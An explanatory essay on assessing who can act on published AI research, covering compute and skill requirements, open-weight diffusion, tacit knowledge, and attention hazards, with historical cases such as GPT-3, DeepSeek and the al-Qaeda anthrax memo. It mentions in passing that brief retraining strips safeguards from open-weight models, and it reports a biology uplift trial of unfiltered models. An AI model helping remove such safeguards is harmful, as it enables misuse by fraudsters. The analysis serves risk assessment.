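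### GPT-3 and the surprise at ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting selected developers use GPT-3 through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The news spread beyond specialists, and in September the Guardian published an opinion article that its editors had assembled from GPT-3's output. By March 2021 OpenAI counted more than 300 applications built on the model, and in November 2021 it removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries. By then, other developers were training similar models.

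OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In a Pew survey in March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had tried it. Pew has no matching figures for GPT-3 in 2021, but they would very likely have been much lower.

The public had partly overlooked a published technology for the two and a half years between the GPT-3 paper and ChatGPT. Anyone who read the paper or followed technology news could have known that a computer could write passable essays. But ChatGPT was also a new product. It was free, required no programming, and let people correct the model or ask follow-up questions in ordinary language. Someone who knew all about GPT-3 in 2021 might still have had no convenient use for it.

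The model had also improved. ChatGPT used a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI finished training in early 2022 and then trained further on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and thought little of it may therefore have judged it correctly.

On 28 November 2022, two days before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers a closely related model called text-davinci-003, which attracted little attention outside the field. The two models weren't identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the free chat page had more to do with the public reaction than any improvement in the model that autumn. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's staff knew what the model could do, but they were surprised by how many people wanted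 to use it.

Someone screening research papers could have spotted GPT-3 in May 2020, but could not have learned from them when a free website would make its abilities widely known.

### DeepSeek and the fall in chip shares

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Journalists blamed DeepSeek, which appeared to have trained a leading model very cheaply.

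Much of the evidence had been public for weeks or months. In May 2024 DeepSeek reported that its V2 model had cost 42.5% less to train than its own earlier 67-billion-parameter model, and its low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. Its V3 report, posted on 27 December, listed 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the final training run, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Meta had reported about 11 times as many hours, on a similar chip, for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

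Machine-learning specialists noticed V3's small budget as soon as DeepSeek released the model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed it out on X. Nvidia's shares, however, closed at $142.62 on 24 January, higher than on the day DeepSeek posted the V3 report. Most investors either hadn't heard of the report or saw no reason to sell.

The second explanation is quite plausible. DeepSeek stated in the report that the $5.576 million excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of catching up with American companies. Cheaper training might also increase demand for chips by letting more companies build models. Nvidia's shares recovered about 9% on the Tuesday, which suggests investors were still working out what the news meant.

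On January 20th DeepSeek also released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. By the 27th DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's US download chart. A new model, an easy way to try it and heavy press coverage all arrived within a week, so the fall can't be attributed to investors finally reading the December report.

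Old information does seem to have contributed. Many news stories in January gave R1's cost as about $6 million, but that figure came from the V3 report published in December. The R1 paper gave no cost, and DeepSeek didn't publish one until September 2025, when it put R1's additional training at $294,000. The January stories resemble the front-page story that moved EntreMed's shares, except that this time there was also a new product.

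A screen should have flagged the V3 report because it claimed a large saving and came with model parameters that anyone could download and test. By 24 January, a group at Berkeley had reproduced part of R1's training method on a simple number game, for less than $30 by its own account. Before the crash, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the technical work was sound. Predicting the crash would have required a separate judgment about what investors believed, which the technical reports didn't cover.

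### Unpublished work

All three companies published enough for an outsider to follow at least the outline of what they had done. That has become less common. The GPT-4 report confirmed the value of predictable scaling, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety.

*Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) traced the change to the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. Albergotti reported that large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. Anthropic told him it would keep publishing all its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Counting a company's papers could therefore make it seem as open as before.

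Google DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google had published those papers in 2017, and competitors had used them to build their own language models.

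The restrictions may also bias what DeepMind does publish. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former staff said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, anyone relying on DeepMind's papers would get too favourable a picture of its models. These accounts are anonymous, though, and nobody outside DeepMind can count the withheld papers. The company still publishes important work, including the 2026 study of 700 Erdős problems.

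A method may be familiar at several competing laboratories without appearing in any paper, because researchers change employers. Fortune (2026) cites data from the research firm Zeki on people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that the stricter publication rules made DeepMind less attractive. The departures coincided with the new rules but may have had other causes. Even if former employees keep their old employer's secrets, they take tacit knowledge with them, including a sense of which approaches failed.

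### Models that companies keep internal

An observer also can't assume that the best model on sale is the best in existence. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. When ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022, the company had already had a considerably stronger model for three months.

A similar gap appeared in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August but said the mathematics model would not be available for months. The essay argues that such gaps could widen. Companies already spend months testing each model before release, and a model that speeds up AI research gives its owner a reason to keep it from competitors. The essay, a commentary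 calling for more government oversight, also predicts that some important systems may never be released, but it bases this on a judgment about incentives rather than on measurement.

Everyone knew the mathematics model existed, but outsiders could examine only its published answers, not the model or the method that produced it. They have even less to go on when a company hasn't announced an internal model.

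Other documents sometimes contain information that research papers don't. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* (November 2026) that Anthropic had warned in a revised S-1 that AI might soon dramatically speed up its progress. An S-1 is the filing that an American company makes before selling shares to the public. Someone who read only research papers would have missed this warning, which referred to a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The warning doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because S-1 filings list many risks that never materialise, partly to protect companies from lawsuits.

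Later that month OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Such figures can show outsiders how fast a laboratory is advancing without revealing its methods. Comparing laboratories would be harder, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model divides it into pieces.

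Before calling a result overlooked, an observer should establish what was available at the time:

| What was public | What the observer can do |
|---|---|
| A full description of the method | Find out who had read it and who could use it |
| A description with important steps missing | Look for replications, and treat the missing steps as secret |
| An announcement or a demonstration only | Ask the company for access or an outside evaluation |
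| Nothing, as far as anyone can tell | Check filings, safety reports and staff accounts, and record that the search was inconclusive |

The date of a discovery and the date of its publication need separate records too. A paper published in April after a six-month embargo may describe something the laboratory knew in October. If an observer counts from April, a competitor's announcement in May will look like a fast response to the paper, but the competitor may have been working on the same idea since the previous year.

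## Working out who could act on an open AI publication

After finding a publication that matters, the observer has to judge who could act on it. An actor needs knowledge, means and a reason to act at the same time. The number of readers is a poor guide because most readers lack the means to use the paper, and so is the number of organisations with powerful computers, because many of them have never heard of it.

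### What use requires

The observer should first name the action. Training a new model from a paper's description, retraining a model that someone else has released, and typing questions into a website are very different tasks, even if one publication inspires all three. Six requirements cover most of what an actor needs to carry out the chosen action.

| Requirement | What to ask about each actor |
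|---|---|
| Awareness | Has someone with the authority to act heard of the result and seen what it is good for? |
| Skill | Has anyone there done similar work, as opposed to reading about it? |
| Computing power | Can it buy, rent or borrow enough suitable chips for long enough? |
| Data | Can it get the text, images or examples that the method needs? |
| Money | Can it pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful one? |
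| Motive | What would it gain, and what would it lose if others found out? |

The observer then goes through the list for each organisation or type of organisation. An example is the paper showing that brief retraining removes a safeguard from an open-weight model. A university machine-learning group probably has everything it needs, and may retrain the model simply to study it. A company that sells a chatbot built on the model has the skill and the hardware, but may not have read the paper and has little to gain. A fraudster who wants an unrestricted model has the motive and can afford to rent a chip for a few hours, but may not know how to retrain the model.

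If someone else posts a retrained copy online, the fraudster only has to download it. The observer should therefore check whether one capable actor could do the hard part for everyone else.

Analysts can also estimate how quickly an actor could get whatever it lacks. People can learn of a paper in an afternoon and rent chips within days, but hiring experienced staff may take months. An organisation that just hasn't heard of the paper is therefore much closer to acting on it than one that lacks only skilled staff.

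### Papers, code, open-weight models and hosted services

The form of a publication determines how much of the work remains for the user.

| What is public | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|
| A paper | The skill to rebuild the method, the data, the computing power for training, and money for failures |
| A paper and its code | Data, computing power for training, and enough skill to adapt the program to different hardware |
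| An open-weight model | Hardware to run the model and some technical skill, with more of both to retrain it |
| A hosted service | An account, the fee and the provider's permission |

Ben Cottier quantified some of these differences in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study he carried out mostly in 2022. For example, he estimated that someone could use BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, to produce 150 million English words in a day for about $240 in computing. A very good computer science graduate with some training in language models would need about three months to set it up. Buying the same number of words from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3 would cost about $4,000 but take almost no skill, so far more people could use the hosted service.

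Using a model was also much cheaper than making one. Cottier estimated that even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much in computing as developing it, with a range of 10% to 68%. He thought hundreds or thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model themselves, though only a few organisations had built one at the time.

Published code makes more difference to groups with few resources. Cottier roughly estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, a group of mostly volunteer researchers, by about two months, but Meta by only about two weeks.

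The forms also differ in how much control the owner keeps. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, log them and close accounts. Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it without anyone's permission, and the owner cannot take the copies back.

### Why multiplying percentages misleads

Suppose that, of 1,000 organisations that might use a new training method, 10% have enough computing power and 10% have read the paper. Multiplying the two shares to get 1%, or 10 organisations, is correct only if the two are independent, meaning that organisations with enough computing power are just as likely as the others to have read the paper. If the same 100 organisations meet both requirements, the answer is 100. If the only readers are in small university departments, it could be zero.

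In general, if *a* of *N* organisations meet one requirement and *b* meet another, the number that meet both lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − *N*) and min(*a*, *b*).

Multiplying the shares of organisations that meet each requirement will often give too low a figure for AI, because organisations that buy thousands of chips also employ people to read papers. The possible error grows with each requirement. If half of the 1,000 organisations meet each of six requirements, multiplying leaves about 16, but the true figure is 500 if the same half meets all six. Multiplying can give too high a figure when one of the requirements is motive, because large companies have the most computing power but also a lot to lose from releasing a model without safeguards.

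A better method is to ask about each requirement only among the organisations that meet the earlier ones. Suppose 100 organisations have the computing power, 60 of those have read the paper, 45 of the 60 have staff who have done similar work, and 20 of the 45 would gain from using the method. The estimate is then 20. An observer can collect real figures, because investigating 100 organisations is far easier than investigating 1,000. It is best to start with a requirement that few organisations meet and that outsiders can check, which for large models is usually computing power.

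### Who built models like GPT-3

The years after GPT-3 provide real examples of organisations that met some requirements but not others. Cottier examined nine language models in detail, including GPT-3 itself, and looked at several others more briefly. These are some of the models of that period:

| Model | Builder | Announced | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | Nobody outside |
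| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | Anyone |

Two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, Meta became the first organisation to openly set out to copy the model, succeed and publish the result. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from those two years came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, or from a collaboration that included one. The biggest obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by getting expertise in training large models.

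He estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, he estimated $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total. Meta had newer chips, up to six times as efficient, and could use methods and software that others had published in the meantime. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

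Money could partly replace skill. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for computing, copying GPT-3 would take people and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a group could afford more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might be enough. An observer who sets a fixed threshold for each requirement would miss this trade-off between money and skill.

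EleutherAI wanted to reproduce GPT-3 so that researchers outside the large companies could study it, and a cloud company called CoreWeave gave it free computing. But the model it released in February 2022 had only 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. BigScience got further with a computing grant worth €3 million from French research agencies. An actor's own funds are therefore a poor guide to how much computing it can obtain.

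Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computing power, but OpenAI built GPT-3 before either of them had a comparable model. Cottier concluded that they seemed not to have realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. After GPT-3 demonstrated this, both companies built their own.

The explanation that companies "lacked the insight" may be too simple, because Baidu's researchers had published evidence of predictable scaling in 2017. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that colleagues there had already begun scaling up language models before GPT-3, and that its success added "an organizational push". Some people at these companies probably understood the idea but had not yet persuaded those who controlled the budget. The awareness requirement therefore applies to someone with the authority to act,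 since one researcher who has read the paper may not be enough.

The study covers only a few models of one type, many of its estimates could be wrong by a large factor, and some of its conclusions rest on interviews and on Cottier's own judgment. It describes conditions only up to late 2022.

### Costs and open-weight models since then

The cost of building the best models has risen, while the cost of matching older ones has fallen. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. But DeepSeek's final training run for V3, a far better model than GPT-3, cost less than half of what Cottier thought OpenAI had paid to train GPT-3 in 2020.

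Costs have fallen even more steeply for older models. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy reported that his open training program, nanochat, could produce a model about as good as GPT-2 for roughly $73, in three hours on eight rented chips. He put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, nearly 600 times as much. Anyone who judged in 2019 that only a well-funded laboratory could train such a model would have been right at the time, but that judgment was far from true by 2026.

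The price of a final training run also leaves out the cost of working out what to run. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. A competitor that reads a full account of a successful method can skip some of those experiments, so it may need much less money than the company that developed the method.

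Many actors will not train a model, because they can wait for an open-weight one that does what they want. In November 2024, Epoch put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The estimates used different measures, so the gap may have narrowed by less than the difference between them. Epoch also found in 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models from about a year earlier.

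If open models trail closed ones by three months, an ability that users can get only through a company's website in January could be available to download in April, when the company can no longer decide who uses it. But an average lag across many tests may not apply to a particular ability, because open models may do relatively well on familiar tests and worse on unusual tasks. The comparison also leaves out closed models that companies keep internal.

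An observer can make a more specific estimate by choosing a test of the relevant ability and a score that would matter. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open-weight model doing so. If no open-weight model has reached it eight months after the first closed model did, the lag is at least eight months. A single strong release can close the gap suddenly, so the observer should date the estimate and update it regularly.

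### What papers leave out

The skill needed to use a publication is harder to estimate than the computing power. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules that people may never be able to write down. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) tested how this affects the spread of a technique by following physicists who were trying to build a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970.

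The laser was a good choice for such a study. It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for parts and instruments that any laser laboratory would have, so money was not the main obstacle. Someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Researchers could also easily tell whether a group had learned the technique by checking whether its laser worked.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalled finding that nobody got the laser to work from published descriptions alone. Everyone who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he reported that nobody succeeded when their only help came from a go-between who had never built one. Personal contact was necessary in these cases, but it did not guarantee success.

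The delay can last for decades. Physicists at Moscow State University reported around 1980 that a small cylinder of sapphire kept vibrating for a remarkably long time after they set it ringing. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), Western groups could not match the result until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy. Missing tacit knowledge explained only part of the delay. Trust was also a problem, because a group that cannot repeat a result may reasonably suspect that it is wrong.

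For an AI publication, the observer can ask who has worked with the original team, and whether anyone else has reproduced the result. If every successful replication comes from former colleagues, the paper probably leaves something out. Released code captures some of the skill, and a trained model captures much more, since a user can run it without knowing how its makers kept the training stable. Cottier thought a team still needed at least two years of combined experience to train a similar model, including practice in finding faults in very large training runs.

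### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret American project in the 1960s found that the right people can make considerable progress using written sources. In 1964, before China's first nuclear test, officials at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They gave the task to three young physicists with recent doctorates, who took part at various times and used only open publications and unclassified help such as computer time.

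The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the reports. After about three person-years of work, the physicists completed a design that the laboratory judged credible. One of them later recalled a senior weapons designer telling them that the design would have produced an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

To limit the tacit knowledge passed on during the test, the laboratory let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint with a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise. It is still hard to know how much they learned from working at a weapons laboratory. Officials have removed most of the technical content from the published reports, so outsiders cannot check it.

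The young physicists at Livermore succeeded, but they only had to design a weapon, whereas the physicists in Collins's study had to build something that worked. According to one of the reports, typical plants for producing the nuclear material cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The young physicists had the skill to design a weapon but met none of the requirements for building one.

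They were also far from typical. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the official in charge suggested not, because the laboratory was selective and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had an advantage over the scientists of the Second World War because they knew that a bomb was possible. GPT-3 encouraged Google and DeepMind in a similar way, since people can see from a working demonstration that the effort is worth making.

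### Can AI replace laboratory experience?

If language models could supply the practical advice that papers omit, many more people might be able to act on published work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and to leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

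From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks modelling the steps used to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff assessing their samples did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain.

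Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double the chance. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

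The participants' habits suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

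The trial does not show that AI help is harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models were also from mid-2025. Later models may be more helpful, and the same models may be more helpful to people with more practice using them.

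On the other hand, the trial made some things easier than they would be in practice. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. So an observer can't infer from their results how many people could do the whole job.

Observers should be cautious about guessing where tacit knowledge matters. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Fewer people finished the core tasks than specialists and experienced forecasters had expected. When the task is safe, it would be better to have a few people from the relevant group try it than to rely on experts' opinions of how difficult that group would find it.

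### Looking for hidden actors

Some actors never announce what they are doing, but their preparations may still be visible. Job advertisements can reveal which skills an organisation lacks. An advertisement for someone who has trained models on thousands of chips at once suggests different plans from an advertisement for someone who can add a chatbot to a website. Staff profiles, patent applications and lawsuits may show where specialists have gone.

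A company's hiring can reveal what it is working on, but not whether it will succeed. In early 2015, reporters learned that Apple was recruiting car specialists, and the battery maker A123 Systems sued Apple for hiring away its engineers. Observers correctly concluded that Apple was working on a car, but Apple cancelled the project in 2024 without selling one.

Purchases are informative when a buyer wants an unusual amount of something with few other uses. In early 1940 a German company tried to buy Norway's entire stock of heavy water, a rare material useful in nuclear research, and would not say why. The French government learned of the request and had the heavy water moved out of the country. For a large AI project, the equivalent signs would be orders for chips, long contracts to rent computing power, and applications for electricity. These are weaker clues, because a company may want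 chips for many purposes, and a small project can rent what it needs under an ordinary account.

A lack of publications can also be a clue. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. While serving in the air force during the war, he kept trying to follow uranium research, and he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on it, though they used to do so regularly. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries had classified the work because they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

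His own discovery had also met with silence. Igor Golovin, who worked with the Soviet project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, recalled that the lack of any American response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were developing a bomb. His recollection is quoted on JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's site.

Flerov wrote to Kurchatov and then, in 1942, to Stalin. He argued that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, according to the Linda Hall Library. He was right that all three countries had secret research, but he could not tell from their silence how far they had got. In 1945 he went to Germany with a Soviet mission, which found that the German project had made little progress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. In the United States, physicists had begun withholding uranium papers in 1940, two years before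 the Manhattan Project started. At first they did this as a precaution, because they feared what the research might lead to.

The letter's influence is also uncertain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. In September 1942, the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* attributes Stalin's decision to start a small weapons programme to both pressure from scientists and intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project. Flerov's inference was good, but his government also had spies who could confirm it.

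The missing papers were strong evidence because researchers in several countries had stopped publishing in a busy field at the same time. An observer who suspects something similar today should compare publication on that subject with publication on neighbouring ones. If a company stops publishing on one training method while its other teams publish as usual, secrecy is a reasonable explanation. If it publishes less about everything, a general change of policy is more likely. The observer should also check whether the authors have moved, changed subject or run out of results.

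How strongly silence suggests a secret project depends on how often teams stop publishing for other reasons. Suppose 80% of teams with a secret project stop publishing, but so do 40% of teams without one. Silence then doubles the odds of a secret project, which raises a 10% chance to about 18%. As more AI companies restrict their papers for commercial reasons, the second percentage rises and silence becomes weaker evidence.

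### Why finding nobody proves little

An observer may check all these signs and find no actor even though one exists. For example, DeepMind dated its Gopher model to December 2020 but did not publish a paper about it until December 2021. During that year, anyone counting the organisations known to have matched GPT-3 would have left out one of the most capable.

The formula for a failed literature search applies here too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular organisation is secretly using a result, and a 40% chance that a search would reveal it if so. An empty search lowers the 5% to about 3%. But the observer usually cares whether any organisation is using the result. If there are 20 such organisations and their decisions are independent, one empty search for each lowers the chance that at least one is using it only from 64% to 46%.

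The searches also tend to miss the same actors, because an organisation that wants to hide may avoid publishing papers, advertising jobs or buying equipment under its own name.

Finding no sign of an activity is stronger evidence that it isn't happening if the activity would leave obvious traces. Training one of the largest models takes a big data centre, a lot of electricity and many staff, so a thorough search that finds none of these is fairly good evidence that a company isn't doing it. Removing a safeguard from a downloaded model may take only a rented chip and a few hours, so an observer should expect to find nothing whether or not someone has done it.

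## Deciding whether to draw attention to a public result

An observer who has found an important paper and has some idea who could use it still has to decide whether to tell anyone. A warning may lead a regulator to prepare for a danger she hadn't heard of, but it may also give someone who wants to cause harm a method they hadn't thought of.

### Attention hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Some information is dangerous because of its detail, such as a blueprint for a weapon. Sometimes the idea alone is enough, because a capable developer can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already in the open literature.

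The danger comes from shortening a search. There are countless ways to do harm, and anyone who wants to do it has to find out which would work. Suppose a searcher faces *n* possible methods, of which *m* would work, and investigates them in random order. On average, the number he investigates before he has found one that works, counting that one, is

(*n* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If only one of 100 methods works, someone who tries them in random order will need about 50 tries on average. At a month per try, that takes more than four years. If someone publishes a list of the five most worrying methods, and the one that works is on it, the average falls to three months, even if the list includes no instructions. Real searchers don't choose at random, so such a list will often save them less time than this.

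Bostrom points out that the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Clumsy attempts to hide an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

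Almost any biology paper might conceivably help someone do harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, therefore suggests the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. An observer who wants to keep quiet about a result should be able to name who might misuse it and how.

### When "it is already public" is a good answer

Pointing to a public result tells the people likely to misuse it nothing new if they already know about it and know that it works. People often dismiss worries about drawing attention to a result by saying that it is already public, but many specialists can have read it while likely misusers remain effectively unaware of it. The fifty machine-learning researchers who consider it routine to remove a model's safeguard by brief retraining rarely meet fraudsters, so they are poor judges of whether fraudsters know about the method.

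A rough estimate of how many people a pointer would enable is

*U* × *r* × *a*,

where *U* is the number of likely misusers who don't know the result, *r* is the share of them the pointer would reach, and *a* is the share of those reached who could and would act on it. If 100 likely misusers are unaware, a newspaper article reaches 30% of them, and a tenth of those act, the article enables three people. A letter to one regulator might reach none. If everyone who might misuse the result already does so, *U* is zero and the article enables nobody.

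The best evidence that misusers know about a method is that they are already using it. Public discussion among them is weaker evidence, since they may discuss many methods without knowing which one works. They can learn which one works from a respected expert's warning, so the warning may be informative even to someone who has seen the paper.

### The al-Qaeda memo of 1999

The evidence people most often cite for attention hazards is a memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul after American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message on the computers from al-Zawahiri to Atif, dated 15 April 1999. He wrote of chemical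 and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he explained, by worrying again and again about how easy they were to make.

Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject, and he listed articles in ordinary scientific journals for someone to obtain. Anyone could read this literature, but he said he looked at it because of his enemies' public worries, which is almost exactly the mechanism Bostrom describes.

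The memo is still only one man's explanation, in a message urging a colleague to support a new project. Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest began earlier:

- Its structure in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998.
- George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced the interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.
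- Abu Khabab, whom al-Qaeda chose to run the new programme, had previously been doing such work on his own or for another group, according to the Long War Journal (2005).
- About six weeks before the memo, Sharaf-al-Din (1999), in *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*, reported confessions to that effect from defendants in an Egyptian military trial. Such confessions are weak evidence.

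Harmouch (2026) also treats the work as the result of a longstanding ambition. The "only" in al-Zawahiri's sentence is therefore hard to accept for the organisation as a whole. He may have meant that the warnings made biological weapons a higher priority, which would still be an attention hazard.

It is also unclear which warnings al-Zawahiri meant. One suggestion is a television appearance in November 1997, in which the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington. A photograph of Cohen holding the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. But al-Zawahiri named no one, and he wrote 17 months after the broadcast. Cohen's warning may also have had benefits, since a month later he announced a plan to vaccinate American troops against anthrax.

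Al-Qaeda's ruling council approved the project in May 1999 with a starting budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist travelled to Europe for it but could not obtain what he needed, and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory in late 2001. The Malaysian police arrested him that December. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

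If the warnings had any effect, they supplied awareness and perhaps a motive, but not skill, materials or much money. The war cut the programme short, so nobody knows whether it would have failed on its own. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought. Anyone using the memo to estimate the harm from a warning should therefore count a small, interrupted programme that the warning may have hastened, rather than an attack.

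### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing the article "The H-Bomb Secret". Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had put it together from public sources. The editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy in February for fact-checking. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren ordered it not to publish those parts.

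The government argued that it could restrict even information from public sources if compiling it created a grave and immediate danger. A compilation can contain information that its parts do not. If three questions each have ten published answers, there are 1,000 combinations, and a reader may have no way of knowing which is right. An author who picks the correct one has ruled out the other 999. Swanson's fish oil work relied on the same principle, since nobody had published the connection between the two groups of papers.

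Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted much of this reasoning. He wrote that Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions. Nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that requires a large industry and many scientists. But the article might let a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists had missed a seemingly elementary idea about chain reactions, and that nobody had noticed for about a year.

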